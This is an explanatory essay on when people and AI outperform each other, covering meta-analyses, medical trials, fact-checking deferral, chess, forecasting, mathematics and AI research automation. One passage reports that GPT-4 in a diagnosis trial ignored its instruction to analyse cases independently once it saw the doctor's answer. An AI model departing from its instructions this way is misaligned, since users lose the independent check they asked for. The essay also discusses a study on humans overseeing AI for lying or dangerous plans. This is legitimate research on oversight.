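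Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, had 145 people and five image-recognition programs sort 4,800 distorted photographs of things such as bears, boats and ovens into 16 categories. They then estimated how closely each pair's confidence in the possible answers rose and fell together, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The correlation was about 0.7 between two people and between 0.65 and 0.75 between two programs, but only about 0.4 between a person and a program.

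That difference could make a person or a program worth adding to the other, even if the one added was less accurate. Steyvers and colleagues tested whether a person and a program together beat both a pair of people and a pair of programs. This is usually harder than synergy, which requires beating only one person and one program, each working alone. Mixed pairs could do this only if the person and the program were about equally accurate. A lower correlation would allow a larger gap in accuracy, but a large enough gap would rule this out even with no correlation.

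The method of combining the answers also mattered. With the most distorted photographs, combining only the answers of a person and a program gave 63.6 per cent accuracy. When the researchers also included how confident each partner was and which categories each tended to confuse, accuracy rose to 74.8 per cent.

Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, tried a similar method on a task that requires expert knowledge. Neuroscientists and three versions of the language model Llama 2 saw two summaries of a study, one real and one with altered results, and had to pick the real one. The models were slightly more accurate than the scientists, but adding a scientist's judgement improved every combination of models. When the researchers ignored confidence, the improvement was no longer reliable. They deliberately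 chose models that were not much better than people, because people might have nothing to add to a far better model. Llama 2 dates from 2023, so we can't tell from these results whether a neuroscientist would still help one of today's best models.

In both of these studies, a statistical program used cases with known answers to learn how to combine the judgements. Those cases gave it the kind of record that makes combination work, and the people never had to decide when to trust the machine. A doctor with an AI tool usually has to make that decision in her head.

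### Counting the same evidence twice

A doctor can easily mistake an AI's answer for independent confirmation of her own. Suppose she sees a faint shadow on an X-ray and suspects pneumonia, and the program's answer is also pneumonia. If the program is responding to the same shadow, its answer adds little to what she already knew. But she may feel much surer and ignore a blood test that is evidence against pneumonia. Economists call this mistake *correlation neglect*.

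*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) describes the benefit of an AI's help as the value of the new information it provides minus the loss from using that information badly. A real person does worse with the AI's help whenever the loss exceeds the value, which would never happen to someone who combined evidence perfectly.

The same six researchers developed this into a more exact model later in the year. Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, treat a person's and an AI's knowledge as collections of small, equally informative clues. The *overlap* is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. A person who completely neglects the correlation adds up the evidence like this:

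total = person's evidence + trust × AI's evidence.

The person adds the AI's evidence, multiplied by their trust in it, to their own evidence, and answers yes if the total favours yes. Trust is 1 for someone who gives the AI's evidence full weight and less for someone who discounts it. Clues that the person and the AI share are counted twice, so a misleading shared clue pushes the total toward the wrong answer twice.

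A better AI can make a person who trusts it fully less accurate than a weak one does. Suppose she has 100 clues and is right 76.0 per cent of the time alone. By the formula in the paper, a weak AI with 10 clues, nine of which she already has, lowers her accuracy to 75.4 per cent. A better AI with 30 clues, 27 of which she has, lowers it to 75.1 per cent, which is about the lowest it gets when she already has 90 per cent of the AI's clues. With an AI that has 100 clues, including 90 of hers, her accuracy is 76.6 per cent.

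The effect is therefore small in this example, and it occurs only while the AI knows less than the person. *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively*, a university press release on WebWire, states more broadly that when overlap and neglect are high, performance suffers more if the AI is more capable. But in the model itself, accuracy recovers as the AI gets stronger. If the person fully trusts the AI, it does harm only when the overlap is above one half and the AI has fewer than (2 × overlap − 1) times as many clues as the person. At 90 per cent overlap, that means fewer than 80 clues for every 100 the person has.

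In the model, the team also stops beating both partners if the AI is too strong. At 90 per cent overlap, the team beats both only while the AI has between 80 and about 107 clues for every 100 of the person's. Above that, the AI does better alone, because the person's own evidence adds too little to make up for the harm from her double-counting. At 30 per cent overlap, the upper limit is about 237. An AI that knows mostly different things from the person is therefore a useful partner over a much wider range of strengths than one that knows mostly the same things.

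If the person trusts the AI less, a weak AI does less harm because she gives the repeated clues less weight. But she also makes poorer use of a strong AI, so the AI overtakes the team sooner.

Kong and colleagues tested the model on ChatBench, an earlier experiment in which online workers answered questions about mathematics, physics and moral reasoning before and after they saw an AI's answer. Seeing it raised their accuracy from 61 to 82 per cent. Only about 7 per cent of the evidence from OpenAI's GPT-4o overlapped with the workers' own, and about 13 per cent of the evidence from Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller model from Meta. The data also ruled out complete correlation neglect, meaning that the workers did not treat the AI's evidence as entirely independent of their own. The main problem was that they trusted the AI too little, giving it only about a quarter of the weight it deserved. Workers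 helped by GPT-4o scored 85 per cent, while GPT-4o alone scored 88.

The researchers then simulated a rule that picked whichever answer was more likely to be right, given the worker's confidence and the AI's record on the question. It raised accuracy with GPT-4o to nearly 88 per cent. With Llama, the rule was 1.4 points less accurate than the workers themselves. The workers could read the AI's reasoning as well as its answer, and with the weaker model this seems to have helped more than better-calibrated trust.

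A study of radiologists provides better evidence of correlation neglect. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, had 227 radiologists assess chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The researchers judged accuracy by the combined opinion of five experienced specialists. The AI was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists, yet its predictions did not improve their diagnoses on average. The predictions improved diagnoses when the AI was very confident and worsened them when it was unsure.

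In the account that best fitted the data, the radiologists made two mistakes. They gave too little weight to the AI's prediction, and they treated it as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. The first mistake alone would not explain the harm, because a radiologist who makes only that mistake still gains something from the predictions.

The clinical history, which the AI did not have, improved the radiologists' diagnoses, so they had useful information to add. But because the radiologists combined it so poorly with the AI's predictions, Agarwal and colleagues calculate that most cases should go either to a radiologist without AI or to the AI alone. If radiologists learned to combine the two correctly, many more patients would be better off with a radiologist who uses AI.

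## What experiments on human-AI teams have found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 other experiments that compared people, AI, and people using AI. On average, the experiments showed augmentation but not synergy.

### The 2024 meta-analysis

Vaccaro and colleagues searched for experiments from January 2020 to June 2023. They included only those that reported how well people alone, the AI alone, and the two together performed. Of 5,126 papers, 74 qualified. These yielded 370 effect sizes, because many experiments tested several versions of a tool or measured several results. Few of the experiments involved the kind of language model people use today.

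Some experiments measured accuracy and others measured error or quality, so the researchers converted every result to a common scale called Hedges' g:

g = J × (team's average − baseline's average) / standard deviation.

The standard deviation measures how much scores vary, and J is a correction slightly below 1 that stops small experiments from exaggerating the difference. The baseline for augmentation is the person alone, while the baseline for synergy is the person or the AI, whichever did better on average.

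The average g was 0.64 for augmentation and −0.23 for synergy. If the standard deviation were 10 points, people with AI would score about 6.4 points more than people alone, but 2.3 points less than the better of people alone and AI alone. In MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, Malone called this the researchers' "most surprising finding". The true augmentation effect may be smaller, because the researchers found signs that experiments in which AI helped people were more likely to be published. They found no such signs for synergy.

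The averages conceal large differences between experiments.

| Experiments | Synergy (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Choosing between fixed options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creating content | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| Person better than AI | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| AI better than person | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

The result for creating content, such as text or images, is based on only 34 effect sizes. It is significantly better than the result for decisions but not significantly above zero. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work often combines an idea, which a person can supply, with a lot of routine detail, which AI fills in well.

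Whether people or the AI did better alone made the biggest difference. In one set of experiments, people used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for different tasks. When they identified birds in photographs, people alone were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and people with the AI 90 per cent. When they tried to spot fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and people with the AI 69 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

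That may be true, but how often people are right when they disagree with the AI also matters, as it did in the medical studies that Campagner and colleagues analysed. If their errors were independent, then when only one of the two was right, it would have been the person 61 per cent of the time for birds and 31 per cent for reviews.

In over 95 per cent of the systems in the meta-analysis, the AI gave advice and a person made the final decision. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to people and AI in advance, which is closer to what Licklider had in mind. Their average g for synergy was 0.22, but the interval, from −0.42 to 0.87, is too wide to show whether dividing the work is better.

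The age of the AI systems does not seem to explain the lack of synergy. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the studies from 2022 and 2023 alone show no overall effect in either direction. But *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a meta-analysis that AI agents keep up to date, covers almost entirely different and more recent studies of generative AI. It again found that people did better with AI than alone, but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Results tended to be better when people and AI divided the work.

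### Whether people had a chance to learn

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) argue in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* that most of these experiments gave people little chance to learn when to trust the AI. They re-examined all 74 papers and found that people typically had one session of about 30 cases, with no practice. Only 10 included outcome feedback, which means telling people the right answer after each case.

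Berger and colleagues then compared the experiments that gave feedback with those that did not.

| Experiments | Effect sizes | Synergy (g) | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| With feedback | 98 | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| Without feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| AI explanations and feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |
| AI explanations, no feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |

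Vaccaro and colleagues found that showing people an AI's explanations made no significant difference overall. The reanalysis suggests that this average may combine two opposite effects. An explanation can make a wrong answer more persuasive, but someone who also learns the right answer can work out which explanations to distrust.

The evidence for this is correlational, because none of the experiments gave feedback to some people and withheld it from others. Those with feedback may have done better for another reason. Three of the four intervals include zero, and the only clear result is the negative one, for explanations without feedback. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's press release, *Human learning is an underestimated factor in the success of human–AI teams*, says the reanalysis suggests that the earlier verdict was overly pessimistic. The reanalysis shows that researchers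 have rarely tested people who had time to learn, but not that such people would achieve synergy.

Learning to rely on a better AI is also not enough for synergy. In case-by-case data from three studies, Berger and colleagues found that people increasingly followed a better AI when they had useful signals about its accuracy. But people also have to learn which of its answers are wrong, and this is much harder in many jobs than in an experiment. A radiologist, for example, may find out only months later, or never, that a patient she sent home had cancer.

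### Doctors with language models

Several medical trials have compared doctors, a language model, and doctors using the model. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, 50 doctors diagnosed complex written cases, some with OpenAI's GPT-4 and some without it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that the median score was 76 per cent with GPT-4 and 74 per cent without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. The doctors may have written poor prompts or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impressions, but the trial did not test either explanation.

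Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, tried to improve collaboration between doctors and AI by instructing GPT-4 to diagnose each case itself, compare its answer with the doctor's, and comment on where they agreed and disagreed. Of the 70 doctors who took part, those who answered first and then consulted the AI improved from 75 to 82 per cent, and those who consulted it from the start scored 85 per cent. The AI alone scored 87 per cent according to the paper's results section and 90 per cent according to its abstract, but it was not significantly better than the doctors who used it.

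Doctors who consulted the AI from the start also did 8.9 percentage points better on the final diagnosis and next steps than those who answered first. This is evidence against the common advice to make people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. The researchers saw signs that when the AI received the doctor's answers along with the case, it did not follow its instruction to analyse the case independently first. This may explain the result, because an AI that relies on the doctor's answers is less likely to correct them.

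In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 doctors answered dermatology questions alone, then could change their answers after seeing the answer of an AI called CORA and the medical texts it cited. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent, though some of the gain may have come from simply thinking again. By the counts in the paper, CORA alone was right in 87.5 per cent of the same cases.

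| Trial | Doctors alone | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues (medians) | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues | 75% | 82% or 85% | 87% |
| Chanda and colleagues | 71% | 83% | 87.5% |

The doctors in Chanda and colleagues' study did worse than CORA for the same reason as the radiologists who read knee scans: when they overrode the AI, they were wrong more often than right. In 48 cases the doctor was right at first and CORA was wrong, and the doctors kept the right answer in 31 of them. In 171 cases the doctor was wrong at first and CORA was right, and the doctors failed to adopt the right answer in 61 of them.

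The citations had a strong influence on these decisions. Doctors switched to a right answer 77 per cent of the time when they judged that at least one cited text supported CORA's answer, compared with 34 per cent when they did not. But they were also more likely to accept a mistake when a citation seemed to support it. When CORA was wrong, they kept their own right answer in only 8 of 23 cases with apparent support, compared with 23 of 25 without it. These numbers are small and the researchers did not vary the citations at random, but a text about the right disease can easily be mistaken for evidence for the wrong diagnosis.

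Doctors have come closer to matching the AI when deciding how to treat a patient. In another trial, 92 doctors worked on five such cases. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* reports that GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 percentage points and added about two minutes per case. Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center's *Better Together* (2025) describes the scores of doctors using GPT-4 as comparable with those of the AI alone. About 3.7 per cent of the answers doctors gave with GPT-4 could have caused mild to moderate harm, compared with 5.3 per cent without it. The potential for severe harm was almost the same with and without GPT-4.

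*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025, updated 2026) reports a more recent trial with a much stronger model and more realistic cases, based on questions that doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford. In April 2026, 101 American general doctors each wrote treatment plans for six of the cases. They used no AI for two, had GPT-5.4 available for two, and could use anything they liked for the other two. The researchers scored the 606 plans against specialists' ratings of thousands of possible actions and penalized more harmful mistakes more heavily.

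The doctors wrote better plans when they had access to AI, but still did worse than leading language models alone. Those who used GPT-5.4 sent it an average of only 1.8 messages per case and often left out its good suggestions. Wu and colleagues calculate that if these doctors had added all of its recommendations to their own, the combined plans would have been better than both the plans they actually wrote and the recommendations GPT-5.4 gave them. This suggests that the doctors knew useful things that GPT-5.4 had left out. However, the combined plans are hypothetical, and a doctor who adds every recommendation is no longer using her judgement to check them.

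Another AI can also provide some of the benefit of a partner. Wu and colleagues had language models review one another's plans, and found that this could reduce harmful mistakes if the final reviewer was strong. A model from a different company reviewed plans better than the model that wrote them, by an average of 2.6 percentage points. They did not test whether a doctor or a second model was the better partner, which a hospital would need to know before paying for the doctor's time.

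### Checking what an AI has written

Google DeepMind found synergy with a different arrangement, in which the AI makes most of the decisions and passes the cases it is unsure about to people. A rule for passing on cases is called *deferral*. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people and an AI check the accuracy of 1,918 sentences that Google's Gemini had written for users. The AI searched the web and judged each sentence 50 times. Its answer was the most common verdict, and its confidence was the share of usable attempts that gave that verdict.

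The people were online workers without special training in fact-checking. Individually they were right 75.1 per cent of the time, and a majority vote of about five people per sentence was right 80.6 per cent of the time. The AI was right 87.7 per cent of the time. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62 per cent or lower, 15 per cent of the total, the AI was right only 60.5 per cent of the time, while the majority vote was right 71.3 per cent of the time. Using the majority vote for those sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3 per cent.

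Jain and colleagues chose the 62 per cent cutoff after they had seen the results, which makes deferral look somewhat better than it would on new sentences. However, other cutoffs also beat the AI alone, and the 62 per cent cutoff worked again when they repeated the test with new ratings.

They also tested nine kinds of AI help on the difficult sentences. When people saw the AI's verdict along with its reasoning or its confidence, they became more accurate where the AI was right and less accurate where it was wrong. Showing only the search results and the passages the AI had selected worked best. This raised individual accuracy from 71.3 to 79.3 per cent where the AI was right, without reducing it where the AI was wrong. With this help and majority votes on the difficult sentences, overall accuracy reached 91.3 per cent.

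People got better at the task with experience, as Berger and colleagues would hope, but this made the AI less useful to them as an assistant. In a later round, individuals working without help were right 82.7 per cent of the time on the full set. Deferral still beat the AI alone, but showing people the evidence no longer improved their answers, and showing them everything, including the AI's verdict and confidence, made them worse on the difficult sentences.

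Deferral has been less successful on other tasks. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 3,957 questions that someone overseeing an AI might face, such as whether it is lying or whether its plan is dangerous. They chose sets of questions that were hard for AI. A majority vote of three people was right 62.5 per cent of the time, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 65.3 per cent. A perfect method of choosing between their answers would have been right 78 per cent of the time.

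The researchers tried several rules for choosing between people's answers and AI's, in 260 combinations of questions, models and measures of confidence. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the results, accuracy averaged 0.3 percentage points below the better of the two sources. The rules fell short mainly because confidence did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones well enough. Given one right answer and one wrong one, Claude Sonnet would have stated more confidence in the right one about 73 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Agreement among the people would have been higher for the right one 64 per cent of the time.

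AI help also seems to have made people worse at catching the AI's mistakes. Where Claude Sonnet was wrong, people without help were right 36.7 per cent of the time, while people who saw three possible answers from the AI were right 20.6 per cent of the time. Overall accuracy was nearly the same, at 62.5 per cent without help and 61.7 per cent with it, because people with help did better where the AI was right. Average accuracy is therefore the wrong measure if a person is there to catch an AI's errors. Shi and colleagues did not assign people to the two conditions at random, so other differences between the groups may have contributed to these results.

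### What laboratory tasks leave out

Most of the medical trials gave doctors and AI the same written case, after someone had already talked to the patient, examined her and decided what to write down. This removes one of the main advantages a doctor may have. Medical Brief reports on a test in which an AI scored 89 per cent on plans for five cases, while doctors using conventional resources scored 34 per cent. But the AI worked only from text, and the test did not cover signals such as how distressed a patient looked. The test showed how well an AI can give a second opinion on paperwork, which is only part of a doctor's job.

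Multiple-choice questions can also make AI look more capable than it would be in practice, because doctors at work do not have a list of options that is guaranteed to contain the diagnosis. Stanford Medicine (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers replaced the correct option in multiple-choice medical questions with "none of the other answers". The reasoning required was the same, but the accuracy of leading AI systems fell sharply, in some cases by more than a third.

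Other features of these experiments make people with AI look worse than they might be at work. Vaccaro and colleagues could include only tasks that people and AI can each do alone. This excludes, for example, a shopkeeper who cannot program but uses AI to build a stock-keeping tool for problems only she knows about. Many participants were online workers or students, who had little reason to be as careful as someone who has to live with the result.

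A single accuracy score also counts all mistakes equally. Suppose an AI makes ten minor errors and one fatal one in a thousand cases. A doctor who checks its work might prevent the fatal error but introduce five more minor ones. The pair would make 15 errors instead of 11 and fail the test for synergy, but most patients would prefer the pair. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that this can be a good reason to keep a person involved. The reason holds only if the person catches the rare serious errors, and most of these experiments were too small to measure that.

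Finally, a session of about an hour cannot show how people change when they use AI every day. They may learn where it fails, or gradually lose the skill they need to notice its mistakes.

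## What happens to the partnership as the machine improves

A person who improves an AI's results today may make them worse in a few years, even if the person's skill stays the same. On a task with right answers, a better AI leaves fewer mistakes to fix, but a person can still overrule its correct answers.

### The ceiling on what a person can add

When a person chooses between their own answer and the AI's, the most they can add to the AI's accuracy is the share of cases where they are right and the AI is wrong. That share cannot exceed the AI's error rate.

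Suppose an AI is right on 990 of 1,000 cases. A doctor who checks its work catches 8 of its 10 errors but wrongly overrides 2 per cent of its right answers, or about 20. That leaves 990 + 8 − 20 = 978 correct cases. Although she is a very good checker, the hospital would make fewer mistakes if it used the AI alone. The table shows the results when the same doctor checks AIs of different accuracy.

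| AI alone (right out of 1,000) | Errors she corrects | Right answers she overrides | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 160 | 16 | 944 |
| 900 | 80 | 18 | 962 |
| 950 | 40 | 19 | 971 |
| 990 | 8 | 20 | 978 |
| 999 | 1 | 20 | 980 |

The final result keeps rising, but the AI alone rises faster and overtakes it. If *a* is the AI's accuracy, *c* the share of its errors she catches and *w* the share of its right answers she wrongly overrides, she helps only while

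c × (1 − a) > w × a.

With *c* at 80 per cent and *w* at 2 per cent, this holds until the AI is right about 97.6 per cent of the time. To help an AI that is right 99 per cent of the time, she would have to wrongly override fewer than 1 in 120 of its right answers, and at 99.9 per cent, fewer than about 1 in 1,250.

The example assumes she behaves the same way with every AI, which is unlikely. She may learn to override a better AI less often, but its remaining errors may be harder to catch, because developers tend to fix the obvious ones first.

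Deferral can keep her useful for longer. If five of the AI's ten errors are among 50 cases where its confidence is low, and she checks only those cases, she corrects four errors and overrides about one right answer. Together they then get about 993 cases right, compared with 990 for the AI alone.

She may also be worth having if the mistakes she corrects are more harmful than the ones she introduces. The mistakes she corrects would have to be about two and a half times as harmful with the 99 per cent AI, and about 25 times as harmful with the 99.9 per cent AI.

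### Centaur chess

The best-known evidence for lasting partnership comes from chess, where people call a player with a computer a "centaur". In 2005 the website Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament, in which players could use any help they liked. Several grandmasters entered with computers, but two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won using three ordinary computers. In *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010), the former world champion Garry Kasparov credited their skill at making their programs analyze the right positions very deeply. He concluded that weak players with a good way of working with machines could beat both a strong computer alone and strong players who worked with machines less well.

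By 2005 computers were better than people at chess. IBM's Deep Blue had beaten Kasparov, the world champion, in 1997, and in June 2005 a supercomputer called Hydra beat Michael Adams, one of the best players in the world, by 5½ points to ½. Yet Kasparov reported that Hydra was no match for a strong player with a fairly weak laptop. So people could still improve a machine's play at least eight years after Deep Blue's win.

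Their advantage did not last, because it came from making up for weaknesses that programmers could fix. The programs of 2005 calculated extremely well but were worse at judging quiet positions and choosing which moves to examine further, so people helped with both. Later programs searched more selectively, and from the late 2010s they used neural networks to judge positions, so people had much less to correct.

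Correspondence chess players have days to think about each move, and the International Correspondence Chess Federation lets them use computers. In recent world championship finals, the great majority of games have been draws. Most experts believe chess is a draw if neither side makes a serious mistake, and players using modern programs rarely make one. A player can still choose an unusual opening or decide which positions the computer should analyze overnight, but these choices seldom change the result.

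The players may still be contributing despite the draws, because both sides have a person and a computer, and two equally helpful people would cancel each other out. A direct test would match a player and a computer against the same program running alone, with the same hardware and time. But even a helpful player could improve little on the results of a program that almost never loses, except by beating weaker opponents more often.

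### Forecasting contests

In forecasting, AI caught up with experts much more suddenly. The forecasting website Metaculus compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots, AI programs that answer the same questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the results of six rounds.

| Round | Professionals' lead (points per question) |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | 11.3 |
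| October–December 2024 | 8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | 17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | 20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | 1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | 0.26 |

In the middle of 2025, these figures would have suggested that people were pulling away. A year later their lead had almost gone.

The summer result is close to a tie, but the reported p-value of 0.935 implies a margin of error of roughly six points, so either team could actually be several points better. In the individual rankings, four professionals still finished above every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring.

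Metaculus also runs a cup that is open to everyone. In autumn 2025, the best of the few simple bots listed in *AI forecasting in 2026* came 23rd among about 540 entrants. By 20 August 2026, AI agents held five of the top ten places in the summer cup, including first. AI systems finished first and second, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026). The forecaster Robert de Neufville had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. He changed his mind in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), though he also works with a company that makes AI forecasters.

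ForecastBench, which compares AI with "superforecasters" (people with exceptional forecasting records), is more disputed. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* concluded that AI had probably caught up. The pseudonymous Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, objects that some of the questions came with a price from a prediction market, where people bet on the answer. None of the 527 forecasters tested by August had reliably beaten that price, and 442 had done worse. Someone who copied the price would therefore have done at least about as well as the best AI or the superforecasters. On those questions, a tie between people and AI may mean only that neither improved much on the market price.

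However, if people and AI really are equally good at forecasting, they have a lot to gain from working together. Forecasts are probabilities, so a team can average them instead of choosing one. Suppose a person gives an event a 60 per cent chance, an AI gives it 80 per cent, and it happens. Their squared errors are 0.16 and 0.04, which average 0.10. The average of their forecasts is 70 per cent, and its squared error is only 0.09. In general,

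error of the average forecast = average of the two errors − (difference between the forecasts)² / 4.

If a person and an AI have the same average error over many questions, the average of their forecasts has a lower error than either one's alone, unless they always agree. Averaging has a similar benefit under the logarithmic scores that Metaculus uses. So the ceiling on choosing between two answers does not apply to averaging, and a person can improve an AI's forecasts without knowing when it is wrong.

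Averaging also helps only while the person's error exceeds the AI's by less than half the average squared difference between their forecasts. If their forecasts typically differ by 20 percentage points, that limit is 0.02. Giving the AI more weight can raise the limit to 0.04, but beyond that, giving the person's forecasts any weight makes the result worse than the AI's alone. *AI forecasting in 2026* puts superforecasters' lead over a leading language model at 0.02 in October 2025. If AI led them by as much, a simple average would stop helping, though a weighted one might not.

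Most tests of mixed teams date from when people outperformed machines. In *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (2024), Schoenegger and colleagues gave two language models the median forecast of a human crowd. This improved the models' accuracy by 17 to 28 per cent, but averaging the human and machine forecasts worked better. In *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (2024), Halawi and colleagues built a system that was less accurate than a human crowd, yet a weighted average of the two was slightly more accurate than the crowd alone. In both cases the weaker partner still made a useful contribution. People may soon be the weaker partner, and their contribution would then remain useful for a while.

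But Wilson also reports that adding weaker forecasters can make a team less accurate. The team of the ten best bots nearly matched the professionals, while a team of all 274 bots trailed them by 12.08 points.

### What mathematicians contributed in 2026

In mathematics, AI now produces proofs that leading mathematicians had failed to find, so it is harder to tell what people add. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each. The equations describe how fluids flow, and the problem is whether a smooth flow can "blow up", meaning its speed becomes infinite. As Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents took 88 hours to prove that a flow can blow up if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. A computer checked the proof.

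By 2000, people had chosen the problem and stated it precisely, including the version with an outside force. What else they contributed is in dispute. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies seeing that work and says Buckmaster's prompts to its coding tool could not have influenced its model. If Buckmaster is right, people supplied an important idea and AI carried it out, but if OpenAI is right, the agents may have needed little more than the problem itself. Checking the proof cannot settle who had the idea, because the proof is correct whichever account is true.

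On 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge released a proof of blow-up without any outside force. Together with Matei Coiculescu, they also proved it for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. Terence Tao (2026) discusses both results in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity*. AI helped heavily with both proofs, but mathematicians were clearly involved throughout. This apparent success for partnership does not establish synergy. People with AI proved something that OpenAI's agents had not, but the agents might have found the same proof with another week of work.

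Google DeepMind's work on the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture raises the same difficulty. The conjecture makes predictions about class groups. Whole numbers factor into primes in only one way, and class groups measure how badly this fails in other number systems. Radar Digital reported in *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* that a team of AI agents proved one case in December 2026 under the guidance of the mathematician Carlo Pagano. "Guidance" could mean picking a promising case, rejecting bad approaches or supplying a crucial idea. Researchers could measure its value by giving the same agents the same problem without Pagano. If they succeeded but took three times as long, his guidance would be useful but not necessary.

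Computers have also taken over much of the work of checking proofs. A mathematician still has to confirm that the computer checked the intended statement, since a small error in a definition can make a theorem trivial. But reading a page of definitions takes far less time than refereeing hundreds of pages of argument.

### When people move to new tasks

Someone who believes the partnership will last could accept all of this and reply that people will move to new tasks. Chess players have little chance to do this because the rules of chess stay the same, but most jobs change. A mathematician who no longer has to write proofs can spend more time choosing problems.

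This reply is about *usefulness across changing tasks*, which means that at any given time, there is some task on which adding a person improves the overall result. Synergy, by contrast, concerns a fixed task. People could lose synergy on every task that exists today and still be useful in 20 years, as long as new tasks keep appearing and people are good at them.

AI companies are a good place to see how the partnership changes, because they use the most advanced systems and have a strong incentive to automate their own work. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that in October 2026 AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on its new model, found no significant acceleration of AI research as a whole.

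The 88 per cent figure shows how often people took part, but by itself it does not distinguish a programmer who redesigned a change from one who answered a single question. It also describes one moment in a quickly changing situation. In November the head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its own successors a major factor in the lab's progress, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). His statement is compatible with people steering most changes, but it is harder to reconcile with the previous month's finding of no significant acceleration.

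A test by Google engineers shows more clearly what steering can involve. In *Optimizing a 200,000-line Python codebase overnight with Gemini 4 Argon*, Weale, Yang and Biernat (2026) left the model to work for 11 hours on speeding up a large program. In the morning they accepted two of its improvements and rejected four. The accepted ones cut one kind of preparation time by about 40 per cent in long sessions. Reviewers who reject two thirds of an AI's proposals are far from the point at which the ceiling matters, provided their rejections are right.

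OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that AI agents at the company worked fewer total hours than its researchers until June 2026. By mid-August, the agents worked 3.1 days for every day of human work. But in the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. People still set priorities, judged which results to pursue and decided whether to release a system.

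OpenAI found that high-level planning made up only a minimal share of the text the agents wrote. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a decision to abandon a project may take one sentence, while the code for the project takes thousands of lines.

Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that by November, agents could complete without help 46 per cent of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They still failed 75 per cent of complex tasks involving the code that runs AI models. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) concludes from early evidence from a new test that it cannot. So people are still useful in AI research, even though AI already does most of the coding.

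OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of researchers' time and hold up progress. Suppose a project takes eight days of programming and two days of deciding what to do. If AI makes the programming ten times faster, the project takes 2.8 days, and deciding goes from 20 per cent of the time to 71 per cent. Even if programming became instant, the project would still take two days. The researcher's decisions therefore matter more to the project's speed, which also gives the company a much stronger reason to automate them.

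OpenAI wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) describes this as a system that could set its own research questions. The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that the main challenge is getting there while keeping people part of the process. Keeping them involved would not be much of a challenge if they were certain to remain useful. He is mostly concerned with control and safety, which can be reasons to involve people even when the research would go faster without them.

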